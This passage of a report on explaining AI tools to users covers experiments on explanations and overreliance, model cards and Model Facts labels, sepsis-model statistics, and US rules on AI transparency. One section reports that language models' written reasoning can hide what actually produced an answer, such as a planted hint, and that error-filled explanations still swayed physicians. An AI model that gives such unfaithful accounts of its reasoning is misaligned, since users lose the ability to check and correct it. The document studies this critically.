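Feature attributions did not improve people's decisions compared with working alone, and they increased overreliance on the AI. When people were given examples, they overrelied less, and people and the AI together did better than either did alone.

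The recordings suggest why. Participants overrode the AI when they already had a strong view of the answer, when the explanation relied on features they thought irrelevant, or when they had reason to think the AI was unreliable on that case. Feature attributions tended to interrupt people as they formed their own view. Examples interfered less, and people could use them to work out which features mattered. When the AI had got an example wrong, people could also see that it might be wrong again.

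That warning is closer to a user-level explanation than to an account of the model's workings. It shows the user how the model performed on two cases like the current one. That is a very small sample, though, and the user may not be able to judge whether the cases are really similar.

The result needs to be replicated because about three-quarters of the participants either used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts, and the researchers describe their statistics as exploratory. Other experiments had less favorable results for examples. Chen and colleagues mention one by Wang and Yin in which examples supported appropriate reliance less well than feature attributions did. In the study of explanation styles described earlier, people who saw examples had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The experiments used different kinds of examples and different tasks,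 so showing similar cases is not yet a safe general recommendation.

### Explaining a system so that users can correct it

A radiologist can accept or reject a suggestion but usually cannot change the software. Some systems let users change the software, which gives them another reason to learn how it works.

For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built AuPair, an internet radio that chose songs for its listeners. Users could rate a song, say it was too mellow, or tell the program to prefer garage rock. All 62 participants learned how to operate it. About half also got 15 minutes of instruction on how it chose songs, including how it used the words people write about artists to decide which artists are similar. Someone who knows this can see why a rare word like "Merseybeat" steers the program better than a common one like "oldies". Participants then used the radio at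 home and returned on the fifth day.

The group given the extra lesson understood the program better than the other group, both at the start and at the end. The other group's understanding did not improve with use, but their confidence in it rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

It is less clear whether the lesson helped people correct the program. Neither the taught group nor the people who understood the program best at the end were significantly more satisfied with their playlists. People whose understanding improved most over the five days did spend less time on the radio and find their effort more worthwhile. However, improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found it. In the taught group, people who improved more also made more adjustments. Understanding may have helped them adjust the program, or adjusting it may have helped them understand.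 Kulesza and colleagues favor the first explanation because the untaught group showed no such link.

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) later tested how much detail such an explanation needs. They gave 17 people explanations that varied in soundness (how truthfully each part described the program) and completeness (how much of the program they covered). Three of the four people who understood the program best had received the most truthful and most complete version, although the team had expected a medium amount of both to work best. Explanations that were truthful but left a lot out produced some of the worst understanding. People lost trust in oversimplified explanations, and one participant could not see why the program kept using loudness and ignoring everything else.

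Even a full list of the program's inputs did not prevent mistakes. Every participant at some point assumed that the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. The study measured understanding, not whether playlists improved. People who understood the program better were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with its recommendations.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes stronger evidence, from an experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data and then retrained it. One group saw information about the data and its quality problems, another saw which features the model used and what rules it roughly followed, and a third saw both. The group that saw both produced significantly more accurate models than either of the others, and the group that saw only the model's workings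 produced the least accurate ones. Knowing how the model worked seems to have helped once people also knew what was wrong with the data.

### Letting users ask for more

Most of the experiments above showed people a fixed explanation, but newer tools let users explore one. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. The tool plots a patient's predicted risk over time and lists the factors behind it. A clinician can click on a factor to see how it has changed, and can read a recommendation written by a language model.

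Clinicians using AICare found the work less demanding and felt more confident in their diagnoses, but they were about as accurate as without it. Greater confidence is a doubtful benefit if accuracy doesn't improve, because a confident clinician may be slower to ask for a second opinion. However, sixteen people are too few to reveal a modest change in accuracy. The study also tested AICare as a whole, so we can't tell what the list of factors contributed.

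Senior clinicians using the tool opened more of the underlying data and tried to find fault with the AI's reasoning, which took them slightly longer. Junior clinicians did less of this and used the display to organise their own analysis. One user may therefore use an explanation to check the AI while another uses the same explanation as a guide, which leaves the second user less protected when it is wrong.

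Showing detail in stages can also reduce the overload that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations of a model's training data. Detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently help people criticise the data better than summaries did. When people could open the same detail step by step, they took in more of it and reported about as little mental effort as people who read the summaries. People preferred the summaries because they felt comfortable, but comfort is a poor guide to whether they had learned enough.

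### Whether written reasoning reflects what produced the answer

Many people now get model-level explanations from chatbots, as a few paragraphs of reasoning. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. They can test this by adding an irrelevant hint to a medical question, such as a note that an expert favours option B. If the model then switches to B and defends it on medical grounds without mentioning the note, its reasoning has left out the cause of the answer.

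Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, warn against treating the rationales that models write in response to diagnostic prompts as a faithful record of their internal process. They also cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer after the fact without mentioning the information that led to it. That study establishes that unfaithful reasoning happens, but it is old by the standards of language models, so clinicians can't use it to judge how often this happens in a current system.

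How much it matters that a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer depends on what the user wants from them. Suppose a chatbot recommends stopping a drug because the patient's potassium is 6.1. The doctor can look up the result and decide whether it justifies stopping the drug. If the record confirms the result and the reasoning is sound, the recommendation is justified even if something else produced it. But a doctor may also want to know whether the chatbot will give the same advice for the next patient. If a phrase in the referral letter caused the recommendation, the reasoning about potassium will mislead the doctor about when the advice will change.

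Reasoning can also be useful in itself. Bokov and colleagues had eight language-model systems write second opinions on 190 difficult published cases, either freely or in a fixed clinical structure. An AI judge, calibrated against physicians' ratings, gave the structured reports higher average scores for seven of the eight systems, although scores depended more on the model than on the format. Nobody used these reports to treat patients, and even a well-organised report may not show how the system actually reached its conclusions.

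A model's written reasoning may persuade people even when it contains errors. Bokov and colleagues cite an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with diagnoses, although the explanations contained many errors. They also cite reviews from 2026 in which clinicians who used language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. Those reviews compare clinicians with and without a model, so they do not show whether the written reasoning helped.

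### A rule for choosing

Kenny and colleagues propose judging every explanation by how well it serves a stated purpose, such as improving a model or helping people decide when to rely on it. For a user deciding whether to follow an AI, internal detail is worth showing if it helps them verify the output, correct the system, or predict when the system will fail.

An explanation helps users verify an output only if it takes less work to check than the task takes to redo, and if users can tell a bad explanation from a good one. Written reasoning that quotes a laboratory value can meet this test. The Michigan heat maps failed it, even though their designers thought the faults were obvious. Before release, developers can test an explanation by giving users some wrong outputs, with and without it, and counting how many they catch. They should also include correct outputs, in case the explanation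 helps users catch errors only by making them reject everything.

People can use an explanation of a model's workings to correct it only if they have some way to change what it does. Knowing that a radio program measures loudness is useful to a listener who can tell it to avoid loud songs. Knowing how lung software sets its threshold is much less useful to a radiologist who can't change the software, but the hospital engineer who can change it needs that information.

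Internal detail is most valuable to developers for predicting what a model will do, but users often need it least for that purpose. Explanations can help people predict new cases, but the gains may be small. Kenny and colleagues describe an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. In a later test, those who had studied explanations of what would have changed the result got 63.6% right, compared with 59.0% for those who had not. It is usually more efficient for someone who understands the model to work out where it fails and tell everyone else. The developers of the flat-price model could study its weights once and then write that it overprices flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

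There are other reasons to examine a model's workings. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that policymakers may want proof that a model used in court does not rely on race. An auditor can examine the weights for that purpose without showing them to the judge. If users can't use the internal details to check, correct or predict anything, developers can put them behind a link and use the screen space to say which cases the tool gets wrong.

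## Writing documentation that states limits usefully

Developers have several standard formats for documenting an AI system, and most include a place to state its limits. Whether readers can act on that information depends on how the developer fills it in.

### Four formats and their readers

Most later formats build on the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish one or two pages with each model they release, in nine sections:

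1. Model details: who built it and when, its version and type, and where to send questions
2. Intended use: the uses and users its developers had in mind, and uses that are out of scope
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may affect its performance
4. Metrics: the measures of performance, and the thresholds that turn scores into decisions
5. Evaluation data: what the developers tested it on, and why
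6. Training data: what it learned from, as far as the developers can disclose this
7. Quantitative analyses: results for each group, and for combinations of groups
8. Ethical considerations
9. Caveats and recommendations

The section on intended use comes closest to an explanation for users. Mitchell and colleagues modelled its list of unsuitable uses on warning labels for food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Anyone can check the length of a text, so a reader can follow this instruction without understanding the model.

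The model card is meant for many readers, from engineers who build on a model to people affected by its decisions. An engineer may want to know the type of network, while someone refused a loan needs to know whom to contact. Two pages leave little room for both, which may be one reason the people Mingels and colleagues interviewed liked the model card least.

The Model Facts label is written only for clinicians who use a model's output. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes the incident that led to it. A team had built a model that predicted at admission which patients would die in hospital, so that staff could discuss goals of care with them early. Someone then asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

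The one-page fact sheet in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* warns clinicians not to use the mortality model to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit their treatment. Such uses would be dangerous because the model learned from patients who received treatment. If intensive care usually saves a certain kind of patient, few of them die, and the model gives them a low risk. Sendak and colleagues recall a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk for this reason. A hospital that used its scores to decide whom to treat less intensively would have endangered those patients.

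The Model Facts label has sections for the model's name, location and version, a summary, how it calculates its score, its test results, directions for use, warnings, and other information. The published example, for a sepsis model, warns clinicians not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. A hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with its own results. *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from DIHI, the Duke University institute behind the label, extends it to cover the 31 source attributes that US rules require.

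The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2024) drafted a longer "applied model card" for health tools. It describes the whole system, including the staff who work with it. The card covers uses and warnings, then "trust ingredients" such as the training data, efforts to reduce bias, maintenance, security and funding, and then results in three columns, for usefulness, fairness and safety. Each column has space for the goal of the measurement, the result, an interpretation and a description of the test. CHAI intends the card mainly for organisations buying or overseeing a tool, so it suits a department head better than a nurse treating a patient.

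AI laboratories publish system cards for their general-purpose models, and these are much longer. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the purposes of such documentation as tracking models over time, auditing compliance and assessing risk, which are tasks for specialists. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form wants to know how often it gets tax questions wrong and how to notice when it does. They can't learn this from an average score on a set of exam questions or a low rate of helping with cyberattacks. A finding that the chatbot makes fewer mistakes about tax when it searches the web would help them, because they can turn search on. But a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developers cannot test them all, and a user may find nothing about their own.

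### From test results to a usable statement

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (about 7%) involved sepsis. With the alert set at a score of 6 or higher, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

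Developers usually turn such counts into two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 33%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool doesn't flag, here 83%. Both are accurate, but a nurse who reads them still doesn't know how likely an alert is to be right, because that also depends on prevalence, meaning how common sepsis is among the patients.

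Among 1,000 patients at 7% prevalence, 70 have sepsis and 930 do not. The model flags 23 of the 70 (33%) and misses the other 47. It also wrongly flags 158 of the 930 (17%).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts are right, or about one in eight, and two-thirds of the sepsis cases get no alert.

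The absence of an alert also means little. Of the 819 patients without one, 47 have sepsis, which is one in 17, compared with one in 14 among all patients. Patient Safety Solutions gives the model's negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who don't have sepsis, as 95%. That is only slightly better than assuming that no patient has sepsis, which would be right 93% of the time.

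A hospital could put all this on a label in five sentences:

> Out of 1,000 patients, about 70 have sepsis. This tool raises an alert for about 181 patients, and 23 of them have sepsis. It misses the other 47. If you see an alert, examine the patient, but expect most alerts to be false. If you see no alert, watch for sepsis as closely as you would without the tool.

A manager deciding whether to keep the model also needs to know how often it finds patients with sepsis whom clinicians have missed. Clinicians had already noticed many of the patients it flagged. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

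The label should also state the threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply to the study, which was that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would also miss more than the 47 cases in the table. The definition of the condition matters too. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. The Michigan team thought this definition was too imprecise to be useful to clinicians.

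### What the area under the curve leaves out

The Michigan study also reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, meaning the model ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. AUC is useful for comparing models on the same patients, and it helped show that this model did worse than its developer had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three outside studies and got 0.65, while Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

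But as Sendak and colleagues point out, the AUC doesn't help a clinician decide how to respond to an alert. It doesn't depend on how common the condition is, and it summarises performance at every possible threshold, including those the hospital doesn't use. If the same model ran with the same sensitivity and specificity in a hospital where 2% of patients had sepsis, only about one alert in 26 would be right, though the AUC could still be 0.63.

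Results for the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, show the problem in real hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They calculated results for each system at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Alerts that were right |
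|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The new version beat the old one at every site, but at least 74% of its alerts were still false.

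The score threshold that caught 60% of cases also varied, from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory. If a label called 30 a high score, staff relying on it at those two hospitals would have different chances of missing a case.

A label must also give the period it covers. Staff at the four sites would have to assess four to eight alerts to find one case of sepsis at any point in a patient's stay, but 21 to 35 to find one that would begin within the next 12 hours. A nurse deciding whether to add a patient to a watch list could use the first figure, but one deciding whether to interrupt other work needs the second.

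### A completed card for a brain-scan tool

CHAI's draft includes a completed card for a tool made by Aidoc that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans and alerts specialists to suspected cases. CHAI says the card is an illustration, not an endorsement, and was still under review. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page links to it as a completed example.

A radiologist can act on several parts of the card. The tool is for patients aged 18 and over whose scans used no contrast dye. It can move a scan up the queue, but the small preview image in the alert is not for diagnosis, so the radiologist still has to read the full scan.

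The results are harder to use. Aidoc reports a sensitivity of 96.15% and a specificity of 94.83% from 220 scans, which corresponds to finding 100 of 104 bleeds and correctly clearing 110 of 116 other scans. Almost half of the test scans showed bleeding, and 100 of 106 alerts were right. If only 5% of a hospital's scans show bleeding, then in every 1,000 scans the tool will flag about 48 of the 50 with bleeds and about 49 of the 950 without, so roughly half its alerts will be false. The card mentions the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, but gives no figure for it. The space for interpreting the result contains a statement that the tool met its 80% performance goal.

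The card doesn't describe the four missed bleeds either. If radiologists knew that all four were small, they could look harder for small bleeds in scans the tool had not flagged. The warning about missed cases covers only the time radiologists may lose, not the risk to a patient whose scan stays in the queue.

The entry under "known biases" is "None", but further down Aidoc states that it had no data on patients' race and found no significant differences by age, gender or location. The test had only four missed bleeds in total, so it could hardly have detected a difference between groups. A more accurate entry would have been "We found no difference by age or gender, but the test was too small to rule one out, and we could not check race."

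### Subgroups and mismatched populations

Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting results for combinations of groups because a tool may work well for women overall and for Black patients overall but badly for Black women. However, each division leaves fewer cases in each group. In the 2026 sepsis study, only 30 of MetroHealth's 1,850 visits with sepsis were by Asian patients. If a tool caught 18 of those 30, its true sensitivity for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. A card should therefore give the number of cases beside each subgroup result, so that readers don't mistake a chance result for a real weakness or strength.

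A model's reliability can also depend on things other than age, sex and race. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that tracked how common sepsis was in each group. But they describe how, during a patient's first hour, the model can't give a reliable score until a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of visits with sepsis met the criteria for it during this gap, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The 60% sensitivity applies to the rest, so the model would have caught only about 42% of all the cases. "Ignore the score in the first hour if the blood count isn't back" is a better warning than a table of AUCs by age group, because any nurse could recognise when it applies.

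Developers often describe a training population and leave readers to work out whether it matters. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the first version of Epic's model used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. A nurse can't do much with that description unless it also explains how the current patients differ and what staff should do as a result.

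A later comparison of hospitals supplied some of the missing information about the first Epic model. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. A cancer centre could write: "This tool has done worse in hospitals with many cancer patients. We have not tested it here. Do not delay an assessment because there is no alert." It should not write that the tool fails on cancer patients, because a comparison of hospitals can't show which patients the model got wrong.

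The words "we have not tested it here" matter because untested uses and known failures call for different responses. If tests show that a tool fails on a certain group, staff should stop using it for that group. If nobody has tested it, the hospital can run it on past records to see how well it works. This distinction appears in the sepsis label, which rules out use in intensive care "without further evaluation".

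### What published cards leave out

In a 2024 analysis cited by Zhang and colleagues, Liang and colleagues examined a large number of model cards. They found that the quality varied widely and that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

More recent work suggests that this has not been fixed. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 requirements, largely from 26 guidelines on AI ethics, and looked for them in ten cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results, and six assessed the risks of using the model. None explained what makes the model more or less accurate, although the original format has a section for this. Ten cards are a small sample, but five were chosen because earlier studies had praised them, and the other five belonged to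 models that were popular at the time.

Popularity is a poor guide to whether a model's card is useful. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found that the most popular had longer cards, with more code examples and links. A good card may attract users, or developers may write better cards for models that already have many users. The study recorded 31 features of the cards, including the number of words, tables and images, but not whether a card stated any limits.

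Some researchers hope that AI can fill the gaps in documentation. Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models write documentation cards from research papers, using 2,541 models and datasets. They found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source, so a system that fills in more fields may fill them in less reliably. An invented limit or test result is worse for a user than a blank, which at least shows that information is missing.

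An AI writer also can't report tests that nobody ran. When Zhang and colleagues had three language models draft the same cards, the drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained so little about them.

### What experiments on readers measured

Most studies of how people read these documents have measured preferences. Mingels and colleagues did this, as did Bracamonte and colleagues in part of a study that gave non-experts short and long model cards. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports that readers in Bracamonte's study considered the long version harder to understand, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Neither result shows how much the readers understood.

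There is less evidence on comprehension. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues as showing that interactive model cards, which let readers explore a model's behaviour, help people understand the model better. Mingels and colleagues cite a study by Frey and colleagues in which readers did not understand the Model Facts label's table of performance and validation results. An interviewee in Mingels and colleagues' own study could work out what such measures meant but said they "can't immediately say whether it's good or not". The table of 1,000 patients above may be easier to understand. Bogucka and colleagues cite research that people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%".

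Bogucka and colleagues came closer to testing what people do with a document. They designed a one-page card on an AI system's risks and benefits and compared it with a full report containing similar information. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each read the card for one hypothetical supermarket system and the report for another. One system identified shoppers by their faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After reading each document, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system.

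Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had read. Emails written with the card scored higher in all three groups, for example 2.92 against 1.91 among the public. Members of the public also finished faster with the card, in about five and a half minutes instead of six and a half, and 70% of them preferred it. But some participants found it too simple for a complex decision.

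The raters gave high marks to emails that made specific arguments about risks, data, benefits and ways to reduce harm. The card covered these topics in short, separate sections, so people may have scored well partly by working through its headings. Neither supporting nor opposing a system counted as correct, so a higher score did not mean a better decision. The experiment shows that a short, well-organised document helps people argue about whether an organisation should use an AI system, which is a different task from the one a nurse has when looking at a sepsis alert.

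None of these studies measured how many of a system's mistakes people caught when they used it after reading its card. Medicine has set a higher standard for similar documents. The drug facts boxes that inspired the Model Facts label went through several randomised trials, and Sendak and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their label needed rigorous testing before anyone adopted it.

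## What the law requires users to be told

Since January 2025, a US rule has required sellers of certified health-record software to give users 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, about the software's predictive tools. The newest version of the Model Facts label takes its source attributes from this rule. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, after a dispute about who reads such documents and whether patients benefit. Two other laws also affect what users learn. US device law exempts some software if professionals can check its recommendations for themselves, and the EU's AI Act requires instructions for use and trained overseers.

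### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health-record software. Vendors don't have to take part, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. The California Department of Justice (2026) cites a federal report that nearly all non-federal acute-care hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified software. A condition of certification therefore affects most of American medicine.

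In January 2024, ONC (2024) published the HTI-1 rule, which set new conditions for decision-support tools. It covered any technology that learns relationships from data and uses them to produce an output such as a prediction, classification or recommendation. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the definition applied regardless of a tool's purpose or level of risk.

For each predictive tool they supplied, vendors had to make the 31 attributes available. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a health-care blog, summarises them:

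- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how its developers validated it and how well it performs
- how they will maintain and monitor it

Nearly all of this is user-level explanation, and little of it covers how the model computes a score. The software also had to let users modify the entries, so a hospital could add results from its own patients. Separately, vendors had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied.

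### The agency's case for repeal

The agency, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to drop both duties less than a year after they began. In its proposed rule HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), it wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no public evidence that the duty had helped patients, for example by leading a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals and clinicians would value the information.

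The agency gave four main reasons:

1. Vendors reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information while treating patients.
2. The expected benefits had not appeared. In HTI-1, the agency had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis prediction alone, because informed hospitals would choose more sensitive models.
3. The duty applied to vendors of certified software but not to other companies selling similar AI.
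4. Vendors said the work was burdensome and held back innovation.

The agency also cited a January 2025 executive order that directed agencies to review actions taken under President Biden's revoked order on AI safety. It acknowledged that it had proposed the source attributes more than six months before Biden's order, but said that many of its aims matched the order's.

The lack of usage data for source attributes proves little. Vendors and hospitals would normally hold any record of who opened the information, and they had no obvious reason to publish it. ASTP/ONC could have asked them for it. In the same proposal, the agency uses vendors' test reports to show that clinicians rely on a different feature, which reconciles medication lists from several sources. Epic's customers, for instance, reconciled 66 million medications. The agency gives no comparable count for source attributes.

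The agency's evidence for the first reason also came early, in an April 2025 letter from the vendors' trade association, less than four months after the duty began. Vendors know their customers, but they also bore the cost of the rule. Savings estimated over ten years can hardly appear in one year, particularly if hospitals must first review a tool, choose another and install it.

Even perfect records of who reads a model's label might show very few readers. A nurse answering a sepsis alert has no time to read about training data, and a committee deciding whether to keep the model might read the label only once. That reading could affect every later patient, but in a usage log the label would seem to be ignored.

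The agency had a stronger argument about benefits. For the label to save lives, someone at the hospital must read it, understand it, and choose or configure a better tool as a result, and clinicians must then act differently. HTI-1 counted the resulting savings without evidence that the earlier steps would happen. Readers had trouble with the performance table on the Model Facts label, which gives some reason to doubt that they would. The agency could fairly ask for proof that the duty was worth its cost, although it had not set up any way to collect it.

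### What hospitals told California

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected on 27 February 2026, the last day for comments. His office, the California Department of Justice, had been asking hospitals since August 2022 how they deal with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. It reports that hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and generally knew little about how the models were built because vendors treated important details as trade secrets. It also reports that some hospitals had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this reduced bias.

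The letter's example of the third problem is an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Removing race from its inputs would not have fixed that. A label stating that the score was based on spending could have helped a hospital see the danger before buying the tool, without anyone needing to understand the algorithm's mathematics.

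Bonta answered each of the agency's reasons. He argued that if clinicians find the labels hard to use, the agency should improve them. He said that uneven regulation does not justify weakening a standard that shapes the whole market, and that transparency can help innovation because hospitals are more willing to adopt tools they trust. He added that an executive order cannot by itself justify repealing a rule, because the law still requires an agency to give adequate reasons.

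To show demand, he cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, the group behind the applied model card. In about 90% of more than 150 responses, members rated AI transparency as important. He also noted that 36 health systems had received the group's cards.

This is good evidence that hospitals want information, but it doesn't show that the federal labels gave them what they needed. California's inquiry began more than two years before the labels became compulsory, so its findings may mostly describe hospitals that had never had a label. The survey covered members of an organisation that promotes model cards, and some of those members were technology companies. It is also easy to agree that "transparency is important", and several people on the Geneva panel did so without having come across the idea before.

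The 36 health systems show that some hospitals want documentation enough to take part in a voluntary scheme, and a supporter of repeal could cite them as proof that the market will supply it. But the systems Bonta names include large customers such as Kaiser Permanente and the University of Texas. A small rural hospital may have more trouble getting answers from a vendor that doesn't have to give them.

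The federal label could not guarantee honest answers either. Epic reported a much higher AUC for its first sepsis model than outside researchers found, and it might have repeated that figure on the label. The label would at least have given hospitals a written claim to test. Bonta himself warned that inadequate or misleading cards would be of little use, and mentioned a Texas settlement with a health-care AI company that, according to his letter, had made false claims to providers.

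### The final rule and the replies to comments

ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a report to Congress by GAO, the US government's audit office, confirms that the rule appeared in the Federal Register two days later and takes effect on 28 December. Three of its amending instructions take effect on 1 January 2027. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, published with the proposal, had listed the decision-support change under the earlier, general effective date. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the end date for both AI duties.

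The agency had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. In the end it removed 14 and revised seven, but it kept to its plan on AI. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the duties to display source attributes, keep them up to date, and manage the risks of predictive tools.

A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the labels, according to the blog Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the labels' real readers are the hospital teams responsible for AI governance, purchasing and safety. According to the blog's summary, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but replied that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and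 the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The first of these replies misses the commenters' point. A purchasing committee doesn't meet at the bedside, so how often clinicians open a label during care doesn't show whether the committee used it. But the argument about committees also lacks evidence, because nobody had studied them or produced records of any that had rejected, replaced or retested a tool because of its source attributes.

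The reply about cost relies on the $1.55 billion estimate, which covers every criterion the agency removed or revised, so it can't be used to determine what the AI labels alone cost. The figure is the present value of about $108 million a year, continued indefinitely. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, said it was still evaluating the rule but was pleased that the agency had adopted a number of its recommendations.

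Other regulators' rules leave gaps. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of devices. The discrimination rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A hospital often can't do that without the vendor's help, and the vendor will no longer have to list those attributes. A rule against discrimination also wouldn't help with a tool that performs equally badly for every group.

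Hospitals can still use their contracts to demand the information. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into each purchase agreement and asking for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A hospital that does this could also record which attributes its committee asked about and whether the answers changed its decision, to fill the gap in the evidence.

### Software that professionals can check for themselves

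The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines.
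3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

A lung-scan tool fails the first condition, no matter how well its developers explain it. A chatbot that advises patients fails the third, because its users aren't professionals. A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and laboratory results behind the suggestion could meet all four.

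The FDA's 2022 guidance explains what the fourth condition involves. The software or its label should state the intended user and patients, list the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The output should also flag any missing or unusual data for the patient. Together these provide both kinds of explanation, since the study results help a doctor judge the tool in general, while a note that a kidney test is missing helps the doctor judge its output for a particular patient.

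In the same guidance, the FDA considered automation bias more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when the user has little time. It therefore treated software for urgent decisions, such as sepsis alerts, as a device. In January 2026, the agency revised its guidance to relax its position on single answers. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

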